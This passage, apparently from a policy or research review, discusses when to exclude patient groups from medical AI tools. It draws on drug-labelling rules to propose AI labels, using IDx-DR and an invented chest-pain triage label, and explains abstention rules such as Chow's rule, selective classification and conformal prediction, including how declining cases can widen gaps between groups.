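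The law may be an obstacle to excluding a group even when the sorting works. Vandersluis and Savulescu acknowledge that rules protecting characteristics such as race and sex may favour releasing a tool to everyone or to nobody, but leave the question to further research. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* (2026) stresses that the right to health in international law is explicitly non-discriminatory. It argues that better average outcomes are not enough if the people left worse off come disproportionately from groups that already suffer the most injustice. Excluding a group but giving its members good human care might meet that standard more easily than giving everyone an app that misdiagnoses some of them.

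Privacy and anti-discrimination rules can also obstruct the testing. A developer has to record race or skin tone to discover that a model fails for a group defined by either. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tension between such monitoring and the law. It recommends that institutions collect only the data they need, for a stated lawful purpose, and limit who can see it.

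### Including everyone on different terms

Vandersluis and Savulescu mention a fourth option, which is to let everyone use the system but tell each group how accurate it is for them. Suppose 2% of people who photograph a mole have melanoma, and a hypothetical app clears 80% of harmless moles in every group. The app catches 90% of melanomas in one group and 70% in another. After an all-clear, the chance of melanoma is about 1 in 390 in the first group and 1 in 130 in the second. A person in the second group who knows this can decide to see a doctor anyway.

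But those figures require enough test data from the group. DermAssist's validation set had only one sample from the darkest skin type. Even if that sample was a melanoma and the model caught it, the lower confidence bound on sensitivity would be 5%, which is too low to be useful. The option therefore suits only groups that the developer has measured and found to be less well served.

A developer can also change the cut-off for a positive result. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* (Abdulrahman and Trengove, 2025) gives the example of a bowel cancer test that does not use AI. The test measures blood in a stool sample, and women tend to have less of it than men, so any single cut-off misses more cancers in women. The UK uses 120 micrograms per gram for everybody. Sweden uses 80 for men and 40 for women, which has made detection more equal but has also led to more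 colonoscopies that find nothing.

Abdulrahman and Trengove would lower a system's threshold for flagging disease in a group where it misses too many cases, provided that the follow-up examination carries little risk and a clinician can catch false alarms. The health service also needs capacity for the extra examinations. The approach would poorly suit settings where a positive result leads straight to risky treatment.

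Sometimes a system does worse for one group but still improves on the care that group now gets. *The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World* (Muyskens, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2024) discusses an eye-screening system from Singapore that caught 100% of referable diabetic retinopathy in Chinese patients, 99.3% in Indian patients and 97.1% in Malay patients. Malays make up at least 20% of Singapore's diabetic patients but only 7.3% of those whom clinics refer to specialists.

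Muyskens and colleagues consider the case where lower attendance at screening explains that whole shortfall. If 1,000 people with the disease attended and 73 of them were Malay, human graders who catch 90% of cases would refer about 66 Malay patients and 834 others. The system would refer 71 Malay patients and all 927 others. Five more Malay patients would get to a specialist, but the Malay share of referrals would fall from 7.3% to 7.1%. They conclude that this is acceptable because every group gains and the gap widens only slightly.

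Their conclusion depends on human graders having a sensitivity of 90%, the low end of the range they report. Elsewhere they describe the graders' sensitivity as roughly equal to the system's. If graders caught 98% of cases in Malay patients, the system would leave those patients slightly worse off, and the argument for including them would fail. A lower cut-off for Malay patients could also close some of the gap in sensitivity. The system had its lowest sensitivity in this group but its highest *specificity*, the share of healthy people it correctly clears (82%, against 76% for Chinese and 73% for Indian patients), which suggests the current cut-off is too strict for them.

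### How an exclusion ends

Each case a deployed system handles produces an input, an output and, once the diagnosis is known, a correct answer to compare the output with. Excluding a group means collecting none of this evidence about it. Suppose a developer started with DermAssist's published training set, barred people with the darkest skin and then gathered 100,000 images from everyone else. It would still have 46 samples of the darkest skin type, but their share of the data would have fallen from 0.28% to 0.04%. Later versions would probably improve most for the people already included, and the developer would have no new evidence to justify lifting the exclusion. Goetz and colleagues warn that such gaps in coverage can worsen existing biases.

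The solution is to keep collecting data from people the system is not yet allowed to advise. An app could send an excluded user's photograph to a dermatologist and return the dermatologist's diagnosis. The user would get an answer and, if she consents, the developer would get a labelled image. Google appears to have sent questionable DermAssist images to a human reviewer, which Vandersluis and Savulescu see as a possible source of more diverse data. They add that a company should not present human work as the algorithm's, and compare doing so to the Mechanical Turk of 1770, a supposed chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside.

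Patients also have to be willing to use the AI. *Patient perceptions of artificial intelligence integration in dermatology* (2025) found that Black people and people with darker skin viewed AI in skin care less favourably, even after the researchers adjusted for income, education and experience with technology. Vandersluis and Savulescu hope that letting others use it first will reassure such groups, but an app that turns them away could just as easily confirm their suspicions.

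Once a developer has a version that might work for the excluded group, the next step is a *silent evaluation*, which Gallifant and colleagues would make mandatory before any active use. The system runs in the background on real patients, and staff store its outputs where the treating clinicians cannot see them. The developer compares these outputs with the patients' diagnoses once they are available. Because nobody acts on the outputs, the system can process excluded patients without its mistakes putting them at risk.

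A silent evaluation depends on accurate diagnoses. If clinicians miss a melanoma that the system flagged, the evaluation will count the flag as a false alarm until somebody finds the cancer. This matters most for groups that already get late diagnoses, so the developer needs long follow-up or a separate expert reading. A silent evaluation also cannot show how clinicians will respond to the outputs. Gallifant and colleagues note that a model in active use changes what clinicians do, so the measures from training may no longer apply.

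Someone then has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Lee and colleagues propose formal decision points throughout a system's life, each with a minimum standard of evidence and a named authority. At each point, the authority can let the system proceed, require more data or testing, restrict its use, or pause or retire it. In their example, a hospital buys software that flags urgent chest X-rays, and one group has too few cases for a stable estimate. The committee records this as a gap in the evidence and can require closer review by radiologists for that group while it collects more data. It must not treat the lack of a statistically significant difference as proof of safety.

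Regulators can settle part of this decision in advance. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker of a medical device describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and how it will assess their effects. The maker of an adults-only eye-screening system might specify how many teenagers with eye disease it will test and what sensitivity the system must reach. Setting the target before the results arrive makes it harder to lower afterwards. But adding a new group of patients may count as a new use, and a regulator could still require a new application for it. A plan also permits a change without requiring the maker to carry it out, so it does not address the concern that makers have little incentive to include an excluded group.

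Widening the domain can hurt people already in it. An update that adds teenagers might lower accuracy in older adults while raising the overall average. Lee and colleagues therefore want vendors and hospitals to document the old and new versions, check the effect on each group and agree beforehand on the conditions for reverting.

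## Writing the exclusions into a label

Once a developer has decided which patients, tasks and settings to exclude, it needs to tell clinics, usually through a label. The US rules for prescription drug labels are among the most detailed. Users can ignore a label, but it records which uses the maker supports.

### How a drug label sorts its limits

The US rule on drug labels, *21 CFR § 201.57* (2017), gives each kind of limit its own place on the label and requires different evidence for each.

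| Part of the label | What it contains | What it takes to get there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indications and usage | The diseases and patients the drug is for | Substantial evidence that it works, normally from well-controlled studies |
| Limitations of use | Narrower limits on an indication, such as no effect in some patients | Evidence that covers only some subgroups, or doubt about the benefit |
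| Contraindications | Situations in which nobody should use the drug | A known hazard that clearly outweighs any possible benefit |
| Boxed warning | The gravest contraindications and warnings, set in a box | Usually clinical data, though serious toxicity in animals can be enough |
| Warnings and precautions | Serious or otherwise important harms, and how to prevent or manage them | Reasonable evidence that the drug is the cause, short of final proof |
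| Use in specific populations | Pregnancy, breastfeeding, children and older people | Whatever researchers know, including that they know too little |

A drug maker must prove benefit to add an indication, while a contraindication requires good evidence of harm. For many patients, nobody has shown either, and drug labels address some of these cases. If the studies in children fall short, for example, the label must include a standard statement that the drug's safety and effectiveness have not been established in that age group.

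The FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011), a guidance document for drug makers, says that a boxed warning can occasionally highlight that a drug works less well in certain patients. AI labels could include the same kind of warning, since a model harms people mostly by being wrong about them.

Under the guidance, drug makers should also name a specific step, such as a lower dose or more frequent monitoring, instead of writing "use with caution", which doesn't show a doctor what to do. They should keep phrases like "do not use" out of the warnings section, because readers take them for contraindications. Each contraindication should describe the situation and what is likely to happen to a patient who gets the drug anyway.

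### The test for a contraindication

The rule allows a contraindication only for "known hazards and not theoretical possibilities". If the maker knows of none, the section must read "None".

For a harm that doctors have already observed, the FDA normally expects a contraindication to meet two conditions. The risk, judged by the harm's likelihood and severity, must outweigh any potential benefit to any patient in that situation, and the evidence that the drug causes the harm must be well established. Because the first condition must hold for every such patient, a drug that is dangerous for most people with kidney disease but the best option for a few would get a warning instead of a contraindication.

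The guidance also lets makers contraindicate a drug for a harm that nobody has yet seen, if data and not just theory support the expectation. The balance of risk and benefit must be as bad as it would be for an observed harm. In addition, either the drug's pharmacology, chemistry or class must make the harm highly likely, or animal studies must raise substantial concern about it. A drug from a class that causes birth defects can therefore be contraindicated in pregnancy before anyone has seen it cause one, as long as the makers state on the label that the harm is only anticipated.

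### Why an untested group does not qualify

DermAssist's validation data included only one sample from the darkest skin type. This is a serious gap, but nobody has measured how often the app misleads people with very dark skin, so it is not a known hazard. Under the test used for drug labels, the contraindications section of the app's label would not mention them.

The allowance for anticipated harm would help in some cases. The drop in performance that Laborie and colleagues found when adult-trained imaging models read children's scans is consistent enough to resemble a class effect. But a contraindication would also require the risk to outweigh any benefit to any child. If a radiologist also reads every scan, a detector that finds half the nodules may still point out one the radiologist missed. The case for a contraindication is much stronger if the software reads alone and a negative result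 ends the examination, so the same model could warrant a contraindication in one hospital and a warning in another.

A developer who copied only the contraindications section from drug labels would therefore leave the most common problem in AI off the label. Worse, a buyer might take "None" to mean the system is safe for everyone.

The indication has to state these limits instead. The drug rule already requires it to describe the limits of a drug's usefulness if the evidence covers only selected subgroups, such as patients with mild disease. A skin app indicated "for people with a skin complaint" covers every skin type, so if its maker has evidence only for the four lightest, the indication should name those four. A second line, like the standard sentence about children, should list the groups for which evidence is missing. Otherwise staff can't tell whether the maker left a group out on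 purpose or never thought about it. Current labels are far from this, since most of the AI device entries that Zapotoczny and colleagues reviewed did not even mention age.

### Off-label use

An indication limits what a maker may claim for a drug, but US doctors may still prescribe it off-label, which can be good medicine. The American Diabetes Association's *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026) lists five drugs that doctors inject into the eye to treat swelling at the centre of the retina. Four are on-label for this use, and the fifth, bevacizumab, is off-label. A trial found that aflibercept, one of the four, gave better results than bevacizumab in eyes with moderately impaired vision, so a doctor who chooses bevacizumab knows roughly what the patient may be giving up.

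Off-label use of a model can go wrong in a less visible way when the patients are from the population it was tested on but the question has changed. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicted patients' risk of dying in hospital at the time they were admitted. It performed well on past records, at outside hospitals and in live use. Its developers and clinicians had agreed to use it to start conversations about palliative care earlier. Then someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

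In a case from Microsoft Research, a model of deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma lower risk scores than other patients. This matched the records, because the hospital had sent asthma patients to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the same scores to decide who needed intensive care might have kept those patients out. A list of excluded groups would not have prevented this, so a model's label also has to limit the decisions that staff may base on its output.

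When an off-label use of a drug becomes common, the FDA can require the label to state that evidence is lacking, if the evidence doesn't support the use. It can also require a specific warning if the use carries a significant risk. Both requirements would suit AI, since developers often learn how people use a model only after release.

### One AI label, exclusion by exclusion

US law treats the eye-screening system LumineticsCore (IDx-DR) as a device, so the drug rule does not apply to it. Its label has a "Contraindications" section, but Digital Diagnostics calls the entries there "exclusion criteria", a term from clinical trials. Sorting these entries by reason, together with the limits in the indication, shows that the heading covers several kinds of exclusion.

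Only one group of exclusions concerns harm from the procedure itself. The label excludes patients who are hypersensitive to light, take medication that causes this hypersensitivity, or have recently had photodynamic therapy, in which a doctor injects a light-activated drug and then treats the eye with a laser. These exclusions come closest to the contraindications on a drug label. The hazard is the camera's light, so it would be the same if a specialist read the photographs instead of the AI.

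The limits on age and equipment reflect missing evidence. US device law counts patients as children until they turn 22, which probably explains the unusual age cut-off. The American Diabetes Association says teenagers with diabetes still need eye screening, so they have to get it another way.

The label allows only one camera, the Topcon NW400. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced by Innolitics, describes a small study in which three operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras of that model. The software gave the same answer every time for 23 of them and one different answer in ten for the other. This is good evidence that results don't depend on who takes the picture or which NW400 they use, but the study didn't test other makes.

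The exclusion of patients who have had laser treatment, eye injections or retinal surgery is partly due to missing evidence. Abràmoff and colleagues kept these patients out of the trial, so it can't show how well the software reads a retina with laser scars. But these patients have usually been under a specialist's care already, and they have little to gain from a screening test in a family doctor's office.

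The remaining exclusions cover patients who need different care whatever the software finds. Someone with blurred vision or floaters needs a prompt eye examination even if the photographs look normal. Someone diagnosed with severe retinopathy needs follow-up from an ophthalmologist rather than more screening.

Testing a patient whose doctor has already diagnosed mild retinopathy would be off-label but not contraindicated. The indication covers only people with no earlier diagnosis, but the list of contraindications does not include mild retinopathy. The difference may be deliberate, or it may just follow from the trial's list of exclusions, which also omits mild retinopathy.

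Pregnant patients are the only group on the contraindications list that did not come from the trial's published exclusion criteria, but the medical reason for excluding them is strong. The American Diabetes Association cites a review of 18 studies of women who had diabetes before they became pregnant. New retinopathy developed in about 15 per 100 pregnancies, and existing disease at the earlier, non-proliferative stage got worse in 31 per 100. The association recommends an eye examination before pregnancy and another in the first trimester, then possibly one every trimester and for a year after the birth, depending on the state of the eyes.

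It is debatable whether pregnancy would pass the drug test. A clinic could remove much of the hazard by repeating the eye screening every trimester instead of after 12 months, and a positive result could help a pregnant patient as much as anyone else. On a drug label, this might appear as a warning with a screening schedule. The exclusion also covers women whose diabetes began during pregnancy, who do not face the same danger. The association does not recommend eye examinations for them during pregnancy, so excluding them probably does them no harm.

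Some of these choices look less settled when compared with the European label for IDx-DR. In Europe, Digital Diagnostics does not exclude pregnant patients, indicates the system for "adults" without mentioning the age of 22, and accepts colour photographs from digital fundus cameras in general. The exclusions for symptoms, diagnosed disease and earlier treatment are nearly the same as in the United States. Pregnancy affects the retina in the same way in both places, so the difference over pregnant patients must come from the regulators or the company.

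The US label also warns that the system does not test for other diseases, such as glaucoma. In the trial, 11 of the 819 people with full results had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software gave six of them a negative result. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about a third of people with an enlarged optic cup have glaucoma, which would be roughly two of the six. These negative results were not errors, because the software does not test for glaucoma, but a patient who hears that her eye test was clear may not realise how narrow the test was.

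If the label followed the FDA's advice to drug makers, each entry would state its consequence. "Pregnant patients" could become "Pregnancy: retinopathy can worsen within months, and a negative result may delay an examination." "Earlier laser treatment" could become "Not tested: accuracy on treated retinas is unknown." The label would still exclude the same patients, but a clinic could tell which exclusion new data might remove.

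### Proposals for AI labels

Most proposals for labelling medical AI would show users a system's purpose, test results and limits. They differ on where the label should state that evidence is missing.

Sendak and colleagues took the episode with the mortality model as a warning and designed a one-page "Model Facts" label. Their example label is for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It warns clinicians not to use the model outside the settings where its developers evaluated it, in intensive care without further evaluation, or after a patient's first episode of sepsis. It also warns against using the score to assign treatment automatically. Every hospital that adopts the model would need a new label with its own results. Sendak and colleagues presented the design as a starting point for discussion and said it still needed rigorous testing.

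In *“Nutrition Facts Labels” for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*, Gerke (2023) proposes eleven kinds of information for the label, including details of the datasets, alternatives to the device and privacy. She would list a model's failure to generalise from one site to another as a contraindication. This is much broader than the test for drugs. Few models have evidence from more than a handful of hospitals, so her rule, applied strictly, would contraindicate most products almost everywhere. Her complaint is sound, though. She describes a hypothetical Black patient whose melanoma goes undetected because the developer trained the software mainly on white skin and the label didn't mention it. A limitation listed under the indication would have warned the dermatologist as well as a contraindication would.

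*Using labels to limit AI misuse in health* (Nsoesie and Ghassemi, 2024) also proposes a label based on the prescription drug label, to steer users away from purposes a model is unsuitable for.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) handles missing evidence best. It recommends that labels give performance, with confidence intervals, for important subgroups of patients, sites and equipment. It also says labels should include limitations too mild for a contraindication, warning or precaution, such as training data that contained only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. Its example *model card*, a short standard summary of a model, has an entry for groups poorly represented in the data. The agency issued the guidance as a draft for comment in January 2025. Even a final version would not bind manufacturers, and the draft does not require a model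 card.

The FDA's worked example shows how easily a label can omit an exclusion. An invented heart-screening model was validated on 25,000 patients, none of whom had a pacemaker, but the indication doesn't mention pacemakers. Even a sample this large can include too few people from some groups. Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders make up 0.3% of it, or about 75 people, and at the example's 20% rate of disease only 15 of them would have it. If the model detected the disease in 13 of those 15, the lower confidence bound on its sensitivity would be 64%, well below the example's 75% minimum. A label based on this trial would need a line about that group even though the overall result is a success.

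Binding rules have more gaps. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every high-risk system to come with instructions for use that cover its purpose, its accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous, including foreseeable misuse. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give performance for specific groups the provider intends the system to be used on. A provider that leaves a group out of the intended purpose would therefore not have to report performance for that group. As adopted, the Act was to apply these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028 at the latest.

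A US health department rule published in January 2024 required suppliers to describe out-of-scope uses for prediction tools that come with certified health-record software. This is close to what Sendak and colleagues had asked for. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Unlike the molecule in a tablet, software can change after the original trial. The FDA's 2018 decision on IDx-DR concerned version 2.0.0, while the US government's device database lists version 2.3 as on sale. According to Innolitics' *K203629*, the manufacturer submitted no new clinical data for an update that the FDA cleared in June 2021. It tested the software, checked that untrained operators could still take good photographs with the new screens, and relied on the original trial for evidence of accuracy. That is reasonable if the part that analyzes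 the retinal images hardly changed. But the published indications give no version number, so a clinic can't tell from them which version the trial tested. Sendak and colleagues put the version at the top of their label and want users to be able to look up what has changed.

An AI label needs a section on inputs that is as strict as the one on patients, because a model acts on data about the patient, whereas a drug acts on the body. The same patient may be inside a model's domain of use when one camera takes her picture and outside it when another does. Data fields with the same name can also differ in meaning. In an FDA example, a hospital and a manufacturer both have a field called "sex", but one records sex at birth and the other records what patients report. The software would accept the entry even though it may not mean what the developers assumed.

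A drug label also relies on a reasonably stable set of uses. A hospital can give a risk score a new purpose in a single meeting, as nearly happened with the mortality model, and a general-purpose chatbot has no single intended use to write down. Nobody can list everything such a system must not do, so a workable label would list a few permitted tasks and exclude any other task until somebody has tested the system on it.

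Local conditions also matter more for AI than for drugs, although they matter for some drugs too. Doctors choose antibiotics partly from local data on which bacteria have become resistant, and Sendak and colleagues use this as their precedent for putting each hospital's own results on the label.

### A specimen label

The model and all the figures in the label below are invented. The model sorts emergency patients with chest pain into an urgent or a standard queue. The pacemaker entry is the only contraindication because it is the only exclusion for which harm has been measured and a safer alternative is available at the same desk.

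| Heading | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Version and sites | Version 3.1, tested at Hospitals A, B and C. Do not apply these results to another version or hospital. |
| Indication | Choosing the urgent or standard queue for adults aged 18 to 89 who arrive with chest pain, except the groups listed below. |
| Evidence | Among 6,200 adults within the indication, 410 had a heart attack. The model put 394 of them in the urgent queue (96%; lower confidence bound 94%). |
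| Contraindication | Patients with a pacemaker. The device alters the heart tracing. In a separate test, the model put 11 of 19 patients with heart attacks in the standard queue, while nurses put 2 there. Send these patients to a triage nurse. |
| Evidence missing | Under 18 or over 89: none tested. Pregnancy: 31 tested, but none had a heart attack. Send these patients to a triage nurse. |
| Different care needed | Patients who have collapsed or are struggling to breathe. Call the emergency team and do not wait for a result. |
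| Inputs | Age, pulse, blood pressure and a 12-lead heart tracing from recorder X or Y. If any input is missing, the model gives no result and a nurse decides. |
| Warning | The standard queue does not rule out a heart attack. The model missed 16 of 410. A nurse must reassess anyone whose pain returns or gets worse. |
| Untested decisions | Do not use the result to send a patient home or to allocate a bed in intensive care. |

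## Setting the rule for when the model declines a case

Under the specimen label for chest pain, a patient goes to a nurse whenever an input is missing. The label has no instruction for a patient who is within the indication and has a complete but hard-to-interpret heart tracing. For such cases, the developer has to decide how uncertain the model may be before it abstains and a person takes over.

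### Chow's rule

Chow solved the simplest version of this problem for machines that read printed characters. Suppose that an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and abstaining costs *d*. If the most likely class has probability *p*, answering with that class is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of answering is also 1 − *p*. Abstaining costs *d* whatever the truth is. The model should therefore answer when

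1 − *p* ≤ *d*, or equivalently *p* ≥ 1 − *d*

If a human review costs a tenth as much as an error, the model should answer only when the top class has a probability of at least 90%. A two-class model never gains by abstaining if a review costs at least half as much as an error, because one class always has a probability of at least 50%. The version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of a review vary from case to case, which would suit a hospital where reviews cost more at night.

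In medicine, one kind of error is usually much worse than the other. Suppose that a missed disease has a loss of 50, a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a human review has a loss of 0.5. If *p* is now the probability of disease, clearing the patient has an expected loss of 50*p* and flagging her has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Clearing is at least as good as a review when 50*p* ≤ 0.5, or *p* ≤ 1%, and flagging is at least as good when 1 − *p* ≤ 0.5, or *p* ≥ 50%. The system should defer when *p* is between 1% and 50%.

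| Probability of disease | Cost of clearing | Cost of flagging | Cost of review | Cheapest action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4% | 0.2 | 0.996 | 0.5 | Clear |
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | Defer |
| 70% | 35 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Flag |

The model assigns a 95% probability that the patient in the middle row is healthy, which would satisfy a plain 90% threshold. But a miss is so costly that the expected cost of clearing her is five times the cost of a review.

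Without reviewers, the policy with the lowest expected penalty would be to clear patients whose risk is below about 2% and flag everyone else. Across most of the range where the system defers, it would otherwise flag the patient, so review mainly saves healthy people from false alarms. The range also depends heavily on the penalty assigned to a review. If that penalty is 0.1, the system should clear patients only up to 0.2% risk and flag them only from 90%. If it is above 0.98, the system should never defer.

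*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form of the rule for any set of losses. The system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss is greater than the loss assigned to abstaining.

The hard part is finding the numbers to put into the rule. Franc and colleagues point out that the losses from errors and abstentions may not be measurable in the same unit. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask readers to imagine quantifying the loss when a car's autopilot hands over to the driver. The probabilities are also hard to obtain. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact class probabilities, which nobody has in practice. If a model reports a 0.8% probability of disease for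 a group of patients when 3% of them are ill, it will clear them at an expected loss of 1.5 each, three times the loss assigned to a review.

### Fixing the error rate or the share of cases answered

A developer who can't put a price on errors can start from coverage and selective risk instead. Let *g*(*x*) be 1 if the system answers case *x* and 0 if it abstains. Then

coverage = P(*g*(*X*) = 1)

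selective risk = P(the answer is wrong | *g*(*X*) = 1)

The table below shows both for ten invented cases, ordered from highest to lowest model confidence. Each row gives the result of setting the threshold at that case's confidence, so the model answers that case and all those above it.

| Threshold | Answer to this case | Coverage | Errors among answered cases | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
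| 99% | Right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 97% | Right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 95% | Right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 92% | Wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 88% | Right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 83% | Right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 76% | Right | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 70% | Wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 61% | Right | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 54% | Wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

A clinic that tolerates a selective risk of 15% would set the threshold at 76% and get answers for seven of the ten cases. Limiting selective risk and then maximising coverage is called *bounded improvement*. A clinic whose staff can review only two cases in ten needs coverage of at least 80%, and would look for the lowest selective risk within that limit. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls this *bounded abstention*. Here the best threshold is 61%, because answering nine cases gives a slightly lower selective risk than answering eight.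 With thousands of cases the curve would be smoother, but it could still go up and down.

Franc and colleagues proved that assigning a penalty to errors, limiting the error rate and limiting abstentions all lead to the same kind of rule. The system answers cases whose expected loss is below a threshold, declines those above it, and may choose at random for cases exactly at the threshold. The approaches give different results when conditions change. If a hospital starts to receive harder cases and resets its threshold to keep the same error rate, the system declines more cases and staff have more work. If the hospital instead keeps the share of declined cases the same, the staff's workload doesn't grow but patients get more wrong answers. Fixing the error rate is the safer choice in medicine, as long as staff have time for the extra cases.

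To draw up such a table, the developer needs a confidence score that ranks cases correctly, but the score doesn't have to be an accurate probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was the network's highest class score, and the second measured how much the prediction varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

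Hendrickx and colleagues add that the rule can also filter cases before the model makes a prediction, as the photograph check in IDx-DR does.

### Giving the threshold a guarantee

A selective risk of 14% in ten cases could easily be luck, especially when the developer has tried ten thresholds and kept the best. Geifman and El-Yaniv devised a procedure that accounts for both the small sample and the choice among thresholds. It starts with a trained model, a confidence score and a fresh set of *m* labelled cases. The developer chooses a maximum error rate and a permitted probability δ that the guarantee fails.

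1. Sort the cases by confidence and put the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the errors among the cases above the threshold and calculate the highest plausible error rate, using the same binomial arithmetic as for group certificates.
3. If that rate is below the maximum, lower the threshold to answer more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
4. Repeat, halving the range each time, which takes about log₂ *m* steps.

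Each step of the search gets an equal share of δ, so the guarantee holds even though the developer has looked at the data several times. But splitting δ means the developer needs more error-free cases. To show at 95% confidence that a single fixed threshold keeps errors below 1%, a developer needs 299 answered cases without an error. If the developer searches for the threshold among 1,000 cases, which takes ten steps, the requirement rises to 528.

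Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure with δ at 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, their network was right 93.5% of the time when it had to answer every case. With a maximum error rate of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, which is harder, a stronger network answered only 26% of the photographs under a 2% limit and 65% under a 10% limit. Newer models would answer more cases, but a model that is often unsure will always have to decline many.

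*Conformal prediction* measures how unusual a new case would look with each possible label, compared with earlier cases, and keeps the labels that are not too unusual. If the new case and the earlier ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them was equally likely, the set of kept labels contains the true label with a probability the developer chooses, such as 95%.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, turn this into an abstention rule for problems with two labels. The system answers when exactly one label is left. It abstains when both remain, because the case is ambiguous, and when neither does, because the case resembles nothing it has seen. The 95% applies to the sets, though, not to the answers. A set with both labels can never be wrong, so the errors concentrate in the other sets. If ε is the permitted error rate for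 the sets, the error rate among the answers is

(ε − share of empty sets) / share of sets with one label

Suppose that ε is 5%, 1% of the sets are empty and 60% contain one label. The error rate among the answers is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.60, or 6.7%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues write that earlier papers used several incorrect versions of this formula. The exact version assumes that the system learns each true label before the next case arrives. Most products would instead use a fixed set of past cases, which requires a further correction.

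A developer can use the formula to estimate the error rate on a new batch before knowing any of the diagnoses, by counting how many sets are empty or contain one label. However, not every level of coverage is possible. In one experiment, a simple model on a dataset of chemicals produced a single label for at most about 40% of cases.

Standard conformal methods for controlling risk assume that a stricter setting never increases it, but in the ten-case table, raising the threshold from 76% to 92% increased the selective risk. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) instead analyzes how far the chosen threshold would move if the developer removed one case from the data. If it would hardly move, the developer can pick the lowest threshold that meets the target and add a small safety margin.

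Angelopoulos tried this on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90% accuracy. Accuracy was just below 90% without the margin and slightly above it with the margin. An older method was much more cautious and answered fewer cases, but it has a stronger guarantee that at least 90% of developers who follow it will get a threshold that meets the target. The new guarantee holds only on average over many possible sets of calibration data. A hospital normally sets its threshold once, and that threshold could be too low even if the average across hospitals meets the target. Where errors are serious, the older kind of guarantee is worth having even though the model answers fewer cases.

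### What the guarantee leaves out

Like group certificates, all these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. But they cover only the population as a whole, so the errors may all fall in one group. If they do, a 2% limit on the overall error rate allows a 40% error rate in a group that supplies 5% of the answers.

One remedy is to calibrate each group separately. In *Mondrian* conformal prediction, the system compares a new case only with earlier cases from the same category, so the chosen error rate for the sets holds in every category. But the error rate among the answers can still differ between groups. With ε at 5% and no empty sets, it is 5.6% in a group where 90% of the sets contain one label, and 20% in a group where only 25% do. A developer who wants equal protection for both groups must limit the error rate among the answers in each group, and find enough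 test cases in each.

### How abstention can widen a gap

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that abstention often does not help most where a model does worst, even though one would expect the model to be unsure there. They trained standard networks on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer. In the X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube to treat it. A model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients with fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis.

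As the networks answered fewer cases, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On a language task, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On a task of recognising celebrities' hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell. The more confident the network was about someone in that group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On the other three datasets, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.

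Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of its confidence when its answer is wrong. Raising the threshold removes cases with margins close to zero, whether the answers were right or wrong, and leaves the confident right answers and confident errors. The remaining cases are mostly right answers if most of a group's margins are positive, and mostly errors if most are negative. They proved that for a common type of symmetric distribution, which includes the bell curve, accuracy rises with the threshold if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below.

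Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose that 90% of cases come from a group in which the model is right 84% of the time, and 10% from a group in which it is right 40% of the time. The margins in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. If the developer raises the threshold until the model answers half of all cases, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 91%. Accuracy rises from 84% to 96% in the large group but falls from 40% to 32% in the small one.

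Even a group that starts above 50% accuracy can fall further behind. Jones and colleagues compared each network with an imaginary one that made the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them over the groups at random. The real networks did worse on the worst group than the imaginary ones did. The larger the gap between groups before any abstention, the harder it is for a model to avoid the problem.

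### What fairer methods achieve

The most convincing remedy is to close the accuracy gap between groups before adding a threshold. Jones and colleagues retrained their networks with a method that minimises the error in whichever group is doing worst. The groups then had similar accuracy before any cases were declined, and the worst group's accuracy rose consistently as the networks declined more cases, though small gaps remained on two datasets. The method requires a group label for each training case, which many medical datasets lack.

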